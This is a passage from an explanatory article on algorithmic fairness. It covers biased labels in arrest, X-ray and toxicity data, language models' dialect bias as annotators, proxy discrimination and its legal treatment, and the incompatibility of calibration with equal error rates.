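If the arrest rate among offenders is known for each group, dividing the group's arrests by that rate gives its number of offenders. In group A, 20 arrests at a rate of 50 percent imply 40 offenders, and in group B, 10 arrests at 25 percent also imply 40. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) takes this approach with people in Harris County, Texas, using national surveys on crime victims and drug use to estimate arrest rates by age, sex, race and type of crime. The result depends on how well the national survey data represent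 the county.

Another common proposal is to count only arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of cases with a white offender and 42 percent with a Black offender. The difference was largest for aggravated assault (62 and 44 percent) and robbery (36 and 19 percent), and smaller for murder (73 and 67 percent) and rape (27 and 25 percent).

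Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders came from where the crimes happened. For simple assault in Tennessee, police in Memphis made arrests in 26 percent of cases and 89 percent of offenders were Black, while in the Nashville area the figures were 54 and 57 percent. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data can't show which explanation is right, and they exclude unreported crimes.

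For drug and traffic offences, by contrast, there is ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The label error can therefore be in opposite directions for different crimes, and a tool that predicts arrest for any offence combines these errors. Restricting the label to violent crime reduces the problem but leaves fewer cases to learn from. When the size of the error is unknown, an auditor can still calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion about fairness. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) sets out a method for doing this.

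### Disease labels in chest X-rays

Large public collections of chest X-rays are too big for experts to label by hand, so software extracts labels such as "No Finding", meaning no sign of disease, from radiologists' written reports. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models trained on such collections more often called sick patients healthy when those patients belonged to under-served groups. A reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), objected that the labels were too noisy to determine whether the models or the data were at fault.

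In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist read 1,200 reports that the software had marked "No Finding". The radiologist agreed with only 64.1 percent of these labels. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did differ by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those between 18 and 40. The models also performed worst on the oldest patients. Inaccurate labels may be part of the reason, although these patients often have several illnesses and may be harder to diagnose.

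However, the label errors don't match the pattern of missed disease. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) tested a newer kind of model that learns from both images and text, using the same hospital's X-rays. The model missed disease more often in women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. The youngest adults had the most accurate labels in the radiologist's check, so something other than label errors probably explains why the model missed disease more often in that group.

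That check could find only mistakes made in turning reports into labels. It would miss any disease the original radiologist had overlooked, because the report wouldn't mention it. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) addresses part of this gap by comparing eight radiologists' readings for 500 patients, and finds that disagreement was not concentrated in any group. But if all the radiologists overlook the same sign, they will agree, and the comparison won't reveal the error. Label errors in these collections are common, but the evidence that they affect Black patients or women more is weak.

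### Annotators and their instructions

Some labels are opinions. Platforms filter abuse with models trained on posts that annotators, often paid online workers, have marked as offensive or harmless. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that in widely used datasets, posts with features of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, were more likely to be labeled toxic. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

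*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports racial bias in models trained on each of five datasets. The bias tended to persist among tweets that contained the same keywords. Even a model trained on expert annotators' labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist at almost twice the rate of other tweets.

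*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that even with perfect labels, a model can pick up and exaggerate a chance association between dialect and abuse, so a biased model does not prove that its labels are biased. Studies of annotators are better evidence of biased labels. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

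The 2022 study links errors to the annotators' beliefs, whereas the earlier experiment changed only what annotators knew, which suggests that showing them a tweet without context causes some of the errors. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) adds that people who speak the dialect are underrepresented among online workers, and many annotators may therefore misread it without any ill will toward its speakers.

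Labeling instructions can also introduce errors. Suppose a platform tells annotators to mark as offensive every post that contains a word from a list of slurs. If members of a targeted group use one of these words jokingly among themselves, annotators who follow the rule will mark those posts too, even if no annotator is prejudiced. The common practice of checking whether annotators agree would not reveal the error, because they would all apply the same rule. The platform would need to change the rule. If the rule is sound but some annotators are prejudiced, it needs to retrain or replace them.

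In a real case that looks similar, Dias Oliva and colleagues found in 2021 that a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated the Twitter accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Such scores would be expected if labelers judged the words and ignored who was speaking to whom, but a model might also learn to score this way from accurate labels.

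*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that giving annotators more context, such as an author's race or dialect, can sometimes encourage their prejudices. Other errors are perceptual. Parikh and colleagues describe how people who outline skin lesions in photographs draw the boundary too tightly or too loosely when the contrast is low, which happens more with certain skin tones.

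### Language models as annotators

Researchers and companies increasingly ask language models to do this labelling. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. One experiment used 35 pairs of short texts. Each pair had the same content in standard American English and in African American English, and the models answered yes-or-no questions about the texts.

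On average, the models labeled the African American English version toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. They labeled its tone professional 77 points less often and its author hireable 31 points less often. The toxicity result is the clearest evidence of label error, because the versions had identical content. The "professional tone" result is more ambiguous, because the question could be read as asking what employers conventionally expect. Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for the penalty.

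In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies, and most of the effects were much smaller. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more aggressive, but the difference averaged only 1.2 points and was statistically significant for just one model. Every model rated people with these names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average, whereas studies of human employers have found that applicants with minority names get fewer callbacks.

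Language models can therefore repeat a human error in one test and reverse it in another. Törnberg suspects that developers trained the models specifically against name discrimination because auditors look for it, but the experiment didn't examine their training. An audit that used only names would miss the large penalty for dialect.

Human annotators did not label the same texts as the models, so the study can't show whether replacing them with a model would make a dataset better or worse. The usual check is to compare a model's labels with human ones, but this may not help if the humans share the model's bias. The agreement among the 19 models doesn't show that they are right, either.

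A language model can also help to correct labels. The survey on toxic speech describes a method in which GPT-3 rewrites a tweet from African American English into a dialect associated with white speakers. If the rewritten tweet counts as harmless, the original gets a harmless label too. The method works only if the rewriting preserves the tweet's meaning.

### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

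A label can correctly record what happened to someone who received help when the outcome of interest is what would have happened without it. Suppose that 100 pupils in group A and 100 in group B each have a 60 percent chance of failing a course without help. A school tutors everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and tutoring cuts the chance of failure to 20 percent. About 20 pupils in group A and 60 in group B then fail, and the school records these results correctly. A model trained on these records will treat group A as low-risk, and the school may then stop the tutoring that lowered the group's risk.

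Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call this an intervention effect, one of five problems they use to explain how labels depart from the outcome decision-makers care about. They write Y* for this outcome, Y for the label and D for the decision, and draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y and Y*, as when cost stands in for need.
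- Intervention effects occur when D changes the outcome, as tutoring does.
- Selective labels occur when the outcome is visible only after one decision, such as granting a loan.
- Selection bias occurs when people's characteristics influenced past decisions, so that some groups have more recorded outcomes than others.
- Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome, as a loan officer's impression of an applicant might.

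Measurement error can affect any label. The other four problems arise only when there is an arrow from D to the outcome. Marking a tweet as toxic doesn't change the tweet, so annotation is subject only to measurement error, while labels recorded by a bank or a court may have all five problems at once.

Guerdan and colleagues also separate two steps that developers often merge. A measurement model estimates Y* from the available records, and a prediction model then predicts this estimate from a person's features. Developers can test the prediction model on held-out data, but not the measurement model, because nobody has recorded Y*. Many systems skip the first step by assuming that Y equals Y*.

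One partial check on a label is to train a model on it and see how well the model predicts other labels, such as hospital stays or a later diagnosis. This works poorly if all the labels share the same error. Chouldechova and colleagues proposed another partial check, a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which evaluators assume that a model predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. A model that predicted medical costs perfectly would still give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient whenever the Black patient was going to receive less care.

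## How other features stand in for group membership

A bank that wants to ignore race can delete the race column from its records before it trains a model. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. It often achieves little, because the other columns contain much of the same information. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, from which someone can predict a protected attribute. (Researchers also call a label a proxy when it stands in for an outcome, as medical cost did for medical need, but that is a different problem.)

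*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives names on CVs as an example of a single feature that reveals gender, and browsing history as an example of a combination of features that does. In such cases, deleting the protected attribute's column doesn't remove the information, because other features still encode it.

### Two weak clues that combine

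Suppose a river divides a town, with a mill on the east side and a port on the west. Few members of group B own cars, so most of them live on the same side as their job. Most members of group A drive to work and live across the river from their job, away from the noise. The bank has records on 100 borrowers from each group, labelled by whether they paid every instalment on time. In group A 80 percent did, and in group B 30 percent did, regardless of where they lived and worked.

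| Home and employer | Group A | Group B | Paid on time, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, mill | 10 | 50 | 38 percent |
| East, port | 40 | 10 | 70 percent |
| West, mill | 40 | 10 | 70 percent |
| West, port | 10 | 30 | 43 percent |

Postcode alone is a poor predictor of group. Someone who guesses B for everyone in the east and A for everyone in the west classifies 110 of the 200 people correctly, or 55 percent. Guessing from employer alone is no more accurate. But someone who knows both and guesses the larger group in each row classifies 160 people correctly, or 80 percent.

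If the model has group membership as a feature and the bank lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of paying on time, the bank will approve everyone in group A and nobody in group B. If the bank deletes the group column, the model can still learn the percentages in the table. The bank will then approve the two middle rows, which contain 80 people from group A and 20 from group B. The gap in approval rates shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60, because 20 people in each group have a combination of home and employer that is more typical of the other group.

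Whether this happens depends on the kind of model. A simple weighted sum can't score both "east and mill" and "west and port" below the other two rows, but a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, can. But weighted sums are good at combining many weak clues. If 101 features each indicated the right group 60 percent of the time, independently of one another within each group, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real features carry overlapping information.

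In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) simulated mortgage borrowers based on applications made in Boston in 1990. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict default from about fifty features. When they removed race, much of the difference in predicted default between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers remained. When they also removed the ten features most correlated with race, the difference became smaller but did not disappear.

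The first result is unsurprising, because Gillis and Spiess built the simulation so that race had no direct effect on default. The differences between the groups came from other features, such as income. The simulation therefore shows that deleting race doesn't equalise predictions, but it doesn't show that the remaining features were merely standing in for race.

### A proxy with no error in the data

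A feature can act as a proxy for group membership even when no learning algorithm is involved. In 2020, Toronto school boards filled online classrooms in alphabetical order, applying a rule that seems unrelated to ethnicity to correct names. Stinson calculates from the 2000 US census that 6.8 percent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 percent of white people. In a group with equal numbers of each, about nine in ten people with such surnames would be Asian or Pacific Islander. The proportions in Toronto may differ.

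Ethnicity predicts a surname's initial much less well than the initial predicts ethnicity, because 93 percent of the Asian people in the census figures had surnames elsewhere in the alphabet. The correlation across the whole population is therefore modest, and an auditor who looked only for strong correlations might miss it. It mattered in Toronto because the shortage of teachers affected only the last classrooms.

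Stinson once supervised a university mathematics exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z were Asian. The sorting did no harm because they had the same desks, light and paper as everyone else. The Toronto boards could have avoided harm by changing their sorting rule, for example by drawing lots, which would have spread the delay across ethnic groups.

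### Johnson's Proxy Problem

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology*, argues that proxies create a dilemma that better programming can't remove. The argument, which Johnson calls the Proxy Problem, has roughly these steps:

1. A learning algorithm relies on whichever available features best predict the label.
2. Because of injustice, membership of a protected group often helps to predict the label, and other features help to predict membership.
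3. If a filter blocks the protected attribute, the algorithm will therefore use proxies, and its decisions will be much the same.
4. Blocking the proxies too removes some of the best available predictors.
5. The less a decision procedure relies on proxies, then, the less accurate it is likely to be.

Johnson gives the example of a philosophy department that tries to hire fairly by removing names from applications and counting publications. But women write about 14 to 16 percent of the papers in philosophy journals, although they make up about a quarter of philosophy faculty. Counting publications therefore disadvantages women, yet a committee that ignored publications might find it harder to identify good candidates.

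The fifth step depends on how one measures accuracy. If "good candidate" means someone who would later get tenure under traditional criteria, the label favours people with more publications, and so reflects whatever obstacles kept women from publishing. Johnson acknowledges this in a note, and adds that any other measure of success would also contain value judgements.

The loan example shows how misleading measured accuracy can be. If an approval counts as a prediction of paying on time, the model that uses postcode and employer matches the bank's records for 130 of the 200 people, or 65 percent. Without those two features, the model gives everyone a 55 percent chance of paying on time, approves everyone, and matches the records for 110 people, or 55 percent. Dropping the proxies seems to lower accuracy by 10 percentage points.

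Now suppose that 80 people in each group actually paid on time, but staff wrongly recorded 50 members of group B, spread evenly across the town, as late payers. Measured against what actually happened, the model with the proxies is right about 100 people (50 percent), and the model without them is right about 160 (80 percent). Removing the proxies therefore improves accuracy by 30 points. The recording error in this example is extreme, but an auditor who had only the bank's records would see the same 10-point loss whether or not the records were right.

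Johnson's dilemma therefore arises only when the labels are unbiased. When the labels are biased against a group, proxies let the model apply that bias to the group's members, and Ceccon and colleagues found the combination of biased labels and proxies especially harmful. Even with unbiased labels, the bank or employer may be able to avoid losing accuracy if it can directly measure what the proxy stands in for.

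### Features that predict only through the group

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA genetic variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership probably predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers.

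Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model also included each person's genetic risk, but would probably predict them as well as before if the model included race instead. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the insurer discriminates by proxy on the basis of genetics but not race, even though African Americans are more likely to pay the higher price.

The same test works on the town. Within each group, the same share of people paid on time in every row, so postcode and employer predict nothing once the model includes group membership. A borrower's existing debts would probably still predict repayment, because heavy debts make repaying harder in either group. Many features are somewhere in between. If a postcode lowers a score by 10 points when the model excludes race and by 4 points when it includes race, about 6 of the 10 points came from the postcode's link with race.

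Tschantz (2022) warns in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that this comparison can mislead. If two features always vary together, some algorithms split the weight equally between them, and each then looks like a proxy for the other. An auditor needs to know something about the subject matter to decide which feature stands in for which. For example, American insurers use credit records to price car insurance. Critics suspect that the records stand in for race or income, but Prince and Schwarcz think much of the evidence suggests that they measure how careful people are.

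Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three reasons why a protected trait might help to predict an outcome, which determine whether more data would help.

| Type | Why the trait predicts the outcome | Example | Would more data end the reliance on proxies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The trait itself causes the outcome | A gene causes Huntington's disease, and visits to a support group's website reveal who may have it | No |
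| Opaque | The trait is linked to a cause that nobody can measure well | Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men | Only if the cause becomes measurable, as when sensors record sudden stops |
| Indirect | The trait is linked to a measurable cause that the data lack | A job requires height, and the model infers sex from viewing habits | Yes, if the employer records height |

They consider proxy discrimination virtually inevitable in the causal and opaque cases when the law forbids using the trait itself, since a powerful algorithm with enough data will find a substitute. In the indirect case, an employer that records height can drop the proxies for sex and predict better than before. Most real traits fall under more than one of these cases. Sex helps predict lifespan partly because of hormones, partly because of social roles that are hard to measure, and partly because of smoking,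 which an insurer can ask about.

### What counts as proxy discrimination

Tschantz distinguishes a feature's capacity to predict a protected attribute from a model's use of that feature. For example, a face photograph usually reveals skin colour, but a model that compares photographs need not use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. Most accounts of proxy discrimination require both capacity and use, but differ on what else is necessary.

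- *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) looks for an intermediate calculation inside the model that predicts the protected attribute and affects the output. In the town, "lives on the same side as the job" would be such a calculation if the definition allowed imperfect prediction. The strictest version requires perfect prediction.
- Kilbertus and colleagues count only features that the protected attribute causally influences, so a correlation with some common cause is not enough.
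- Prince and Schwarcz require that the feature be useful because of its link with the protected trait.
- The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman focuses on intention. A firm discriminates by proxy, in Hellman's sense, when it selects one group in order to reach another, as when it hires from the top tenth of a law school class to find effective lawyers. This need not be wrong.

Writers also disagree about what makes proxy discrimination wrong when nobody intends it. Grimmelmann and Westreich argue that employers may not do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly. Prince and Schwarcz stress that the outcomes are the same as if the law had allowed use of the trait. Alexander and Cole are more hesitant. They think the law bans even statistically justified discrimination partly because openly sorting people by race reinforces contempt, which an unnoticed proxy can't do. They recognise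 that this argument weakens once someone discovers the proxy.

Tschantz concludes that no single definition is right. A broad definition would forbid almost all classification, because nearly every feature is at least weakly correlated with some protected attribute, and a narrow one would miss many cases that worry people.

Under European and British case law, treating someone less favourably because of a feature "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute can be direct discrimination, for which there is generally no defence (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*). Refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant is the standard example. In a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule counted as direct sex discrimination because everyone it disadvantaged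 was a man.

Under that British test, the model in the town would probably not be directly discriminatory, because it also refuses 20 members of group A. It might still be indirectly discriminatory, but the bank could try to justify it. The EU's top court has been somewhat more flexible. It suggested that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct discrimination because some religions require head coverings, even though people also wear large political signs. But it has refused to treat country of birth as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

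Two features can also be inextricably linked to group membership in combination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an employer that requires applicants to have attended a certain school and to be above a certain age. If the school admitted only boys until a particular year, the two requirements together may exclude every woman, though neither does so alone. It is unclear how complicated a combination courts would accept.

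In the United States, deliberately using a proxy to exclude a group is disparate treatment. Lenders did this when they refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. Unintentional proxy use normally falls under disparate impact, where a firm can defend a practice as a business necessity. Prince and Schwarcz expect this defence to succeed easily, because a model that uses proxies usually predicts something the firm cares about. For lenders, the 2026 federal rule excludes disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

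Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes that courts prefer the decision tool with the weakest total proxy power. If two models predict repayment equally well and only one uses postcodes, the lender should choose the model without them. Fagan notes that the choice is harder when the models' results differ, as in Johnson's dilemma.

### Features that are less informative for one group

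A feature can disadvantage a group without standing in for membership in it. Someone who has rarely borrowed has a credit history with few entries, so a lender can learn little from it. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that the standard deviation of the random error in credit scores is about twice as large for minority consumers as for others. By the same estimates, which depend on an economic model, this difference accounts for roughly half of the disparity in access to credit.

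Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 60 of whom would repay. Applicants in Group A have long credit histories, so their scores separate them well: 60 score 90 percent and 40 score 15 percent. Applicants in Group B have short histories, and their scores are closer to the average: 20 score 90 percent, 60 score 60 percent and 20 score 30 percent. All the scores are calibrated, meaning that the percentage of applicants who repay at each score equals the score.

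| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lends at 75 percent or above: good borrowers refused | 6 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Bank lends at 75 percent or above: bad borrowers approved | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Bank lends at 55 percent or above: good borrowers refused | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Bank lends at 55 percent or above: bad borrowers approved | 6 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

With the higher threshold, the bank refuses most of the good borrowers in group B because it can't distinguish them from the rest using their files. With the lower threshold, it treats good borrowers in both groups equally but approves far more people in group B who will default. Group B has more total errors under both thresholds, even though the labels are correct and the groups repay equally often.

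Deleting the protected attribute can make this problem worse. Gillis and Spiess consider a credit score that penalises borrowers for taking loans from finance companies, which minority borrowers may use more often because mainstream banks have not served them. A model that includes race could learn to give the score less weight for minority borrowers, but a model without race may have to use the same weight for everyone. A lender that included race would risk a claim of disparate treatment, so the law may discourage a correction that would help minority borrowers.

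A better algorithm may not help much. *How Costly is Noise?* traces the difference in error mainly to the credit reports rather than the scoring formulas. The gap may also persist because people who are denied credit have fewer chances to build a credit history.

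## Accurate data about unequal conditions

A lender's files can be complete, correct and equally informative about everyone, and still put a group at a disadvantage if past or present injustice has left its members with less money, worse schooling or poorer health.

Johnson gives the example of a program that predicts who is good with computers. If older people really are worse with computers on average, perhaps because employers trained only their younger staff, even a random sample with accurate labels would show the difference. Johnson asks whether unproblematic training data exist at all in areas of life that injustice has shaped.

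### Statistical bias and societal bias

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) defines statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. This includes unrepresentative sampling and measurement error. Societal bias is present when the data record objectionable social structures, which can happen even if the data are representative and accurate.

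Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from societal bias by imagining a perfect measure of crime. The data would have no statistical bias, but they would still have societal bias, because crime rates reflect social conditions and decisions about what counts as a crime. For example, if a city outlaws sleeping in public, a perfect count of offences will include many by homeless people.

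Better sampling and labels reduce statistical bias but not societal bias. Mitchell and colleagues say that societal bias may require collecting different data, or may have no technical solution.

Lenders and courts already leave some accurate information out of their decisions for moral reasons. American credit reports omit a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, and the developers of one pretrial risk tool stopped counting old failures to appear in court. Both practices reflect a judgement about how long a past failure should count against someone.

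### Two assumptions about what the data show

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the traits on which someone would like to base a decision from the features they can measure. A college might want students with grit, meaning passion and perseverance towards a goal, but have only their answers to a survey. The college therefore has to assume something about how the trait relates to the answers. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions:

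- "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements preserve the differences between people. If d is the true difference between two applicants and d′ is the measured one, then |d − d′| ≤ ε for every pair, where ε is a small number.
- "We're all equal" means that the trait has almost the same distribution in every group. Any large difference between the groups' scores must then come from the measuring.

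*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses stricter versions, in which the measurements are exactly right or the groups exactly equal.

Suppose that group A averages 70 on an entrance test and group B averages 60. If the test measures applicants accurately, the college can rank them by score, and similar applicants will get similar rankings, although an admission cutoff will still separate some nearly identical people. If the groups are equal, the college should admit the same share of applicants from each. Admitting equal shares would pass over better-prepared members of group A if the ten-point difference is real, and ranking by score would turn away equally capable members of group B if it isn't.

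When the data are accurate, the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get" holds. But they also allow a moral reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the college should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside the applicants' control, such as bad local schools. The mathematics is the same for the factual and moral readings, but a test could refute only the factual claim that the groups are equally prepared, not the moral claim that a college should disregard the effects of bad schools.

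A test that accurately measures preparation at 18 can still be a poor measure of potential at birth. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who suggests that people disagree about when in life society should stop equalising opportunities and start holding individuals responsible for their efforts. Two admissions officers could therefore agree on every fact about a test and still disagree about whether to take its scores at face value.

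*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that assumptions like these explain much of the apparent conflict between treating similar individuals alike and treating groups alike. Someone who sees no structural discrimination in the data can accept calibration, which lets outcomes differ between groups whose recorded rates differ.

### Whether accurate records can be biased

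The best argument for calling accurate records unbiased is that people need them to make good decisions. A hospital that planned for the rates of illness in a just society would have too few beds for the people who are actually sick. A bank that lent according to the incomes people should have had would make loans that some couldn't repay, and a default can damage a borrower's credit. Altering the records could also hide the injustice. Fazelpour and Danks mention efforts to use biased predictions to detect real-world biases that nobody had noticed. If the records are accurate, the wrong must be in society or in how someone uses the records.

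According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Benjamin Eva holds that a model's average risk score for a group should follow the group's actual rate of the outcome, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one was riskier. But knowing that groups differ doesn't settle whether to treat them differently. The encyclopedia's counterexample is airport screening, where everyone's bags are scanned although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people consider this the fairest way to screen.

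People who compare the data with a just world can object that calling accurate data "unbiased" without qualification makes existing conditions look like a neutral baseline. But nobody has records from a just world, and people who agree that the present one is unjust may disagree about what those records would contain.

Two people can agree on the standard and still disagree about whether a bank should act on accurate files. Deborah Hellman's argument about compounding injustice addresses that question and doesn't depend on calling the data biased. Suppose past discrimination left a family with little wealth, and a bank refuses the family a loan because of its low wealth. The refusal extends the earlier injustice to credit and adds to its effects. Hellman argues that the bank therefore has a moral reason not to refuse, even if it had no part in the original wrong. Other reasons, such as a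 high risk of default, can outweigh this one.

The reason to avoid compounding injustice can matter, especially when it is easy to act on, even if almost any decision based on past records might compound some injustice and the reason therefore gives little guidance. Fazelpour and Danks consider a university that predicts student success from grades. If minority students face extra obstacles in their first year, predicting second-year grades instead of first-year grades may disadvantage them less, and both sets of grades can be accurate. Mitchell and colleagues note that a lender could offer longer loans at lower interest instead of choosing only between approval and refusal.

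Benjamin Eidelson's concern is that society suffers when wealth and status divide along lines such as race. His concern is about the consequences of a decision, whereas Hellman's is about the history behind it. If a wrongful conviction ruined a man from a prosperous group, a bank that refused him credit would compound an injustice but do little to entrench inequality between groups.

Some critics of existing inequality also have reason not to treat it as a defect in data. Hoffmann's *Where fairness fails* (2019) warns that the search for "bad data" can replace the search for "bad actors". In both cases, people look for one faulty part to fix and leave the wider social structure alone.

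### Why unequal base rates force a choice between fairness measures

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome that a model predicts. When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect model can't both be calibrated and make errors at equal rates in the two groups, even if the data are faultless.

Suppose a court has perfect records of who reoffends, and a risk tool gives each defendant a score of either 60 or 20 percent. A score of 60 percent counts as high-risk and leads to stricter supervision.

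| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| Score 60 percent: high-risk | 50 | 25 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Score 20 percent: low-risk | 50 | 75 |
| Low-risk defendants who reoffend | 10 | 15 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33 percent) | 10 of 70 (14 percent) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25 percent) | 15 of 30 (50 percent) |

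The tool is calibrated, because in each group 60 percent of the defendants labeled high-risk and 20 percent of those labeled low-risk reoffend. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be labeled high-risk.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects these quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

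Here p is the base rate, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the tool flags wrongly. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate. For group A this is 40/60 × 40/60 × 0.75, or 33 percent.

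Now suppose the court requires PPV and FNR to be the same for both groups. The only term on the right-hand side that still differs is p/(1 − p), which is 40/60 for group A and 30/70 for group B. Group A's false positive rate must therefore be about 1.6 times group B's, unless the tool produces no false positives or flags nobody who reoffends.

If the court instead gave group B the same error rates as group A, the high-risk label would mean different things for the two groups. About 60 percent of high-risk defendants in group A would reoffend, but only 49 percent in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the label differently depending on the defendant's group.

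COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica criticised, fits this pattern. In the Florida data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested. Chouldechova calculates that if the high-risk label had the same predictive value for both groups, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. She suggests that letting the predictive values differ may sometimes be better, for instance by using a different threshold for each group.

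Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores with no threshold applied. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score among people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and the average score among people who don't reoffend is also the same in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

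A little algebra shows why. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). If x and y are the same for two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means that everyone who reoffends has a score of 100 percent and everyone else has a score of zero.

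Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to human judges as much as to software, so a court can't avoid it by abandoning algorithms.

Unequal error rates alone are therefore not evidence of unrepresentative data or wrong labels. Calibration does not rule out these faults either. The COMPAS data, for example, record rearrests rather than all new crimes, and Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015.

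The theorem also helps explain how injustice can harm people who never do what the model predicts. If poverty raises a group's rate of reoffending, a tool with the same PPV and FNR for every group will wrongly flag a larger share of that group's members who don't reoffend. Whether this hurts them depends on what happens to people who are flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a false positive that leads to prison is very different from one that leads to extra services. Ben Green and Lily Hu object more generally to calling the theorem an impossibility of fairness, because it proves only that certain statistics are incompatible.

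### What a claim about a world without injustice requires

Anyone who compares data with a just world has to decide which injustices to leave out of that world and what else would be different. If employers had never kept minority workers out of steady jobs, those workers would have had higher incomes. They might also have lived in other neighbourhoods and chosen other careers, and everyone else's wages might have been different too.

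Researchers usually ask a narrower question, such as whether an employer would have hired a Black applicant if the applicant had been white. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the answer depends on what stays fixed. The imagined white applicant could have the real applicant's education, or the education the real applicant would have had if white. Researchers who consider race's influence on education part of the injustice will prefer the second comparison.

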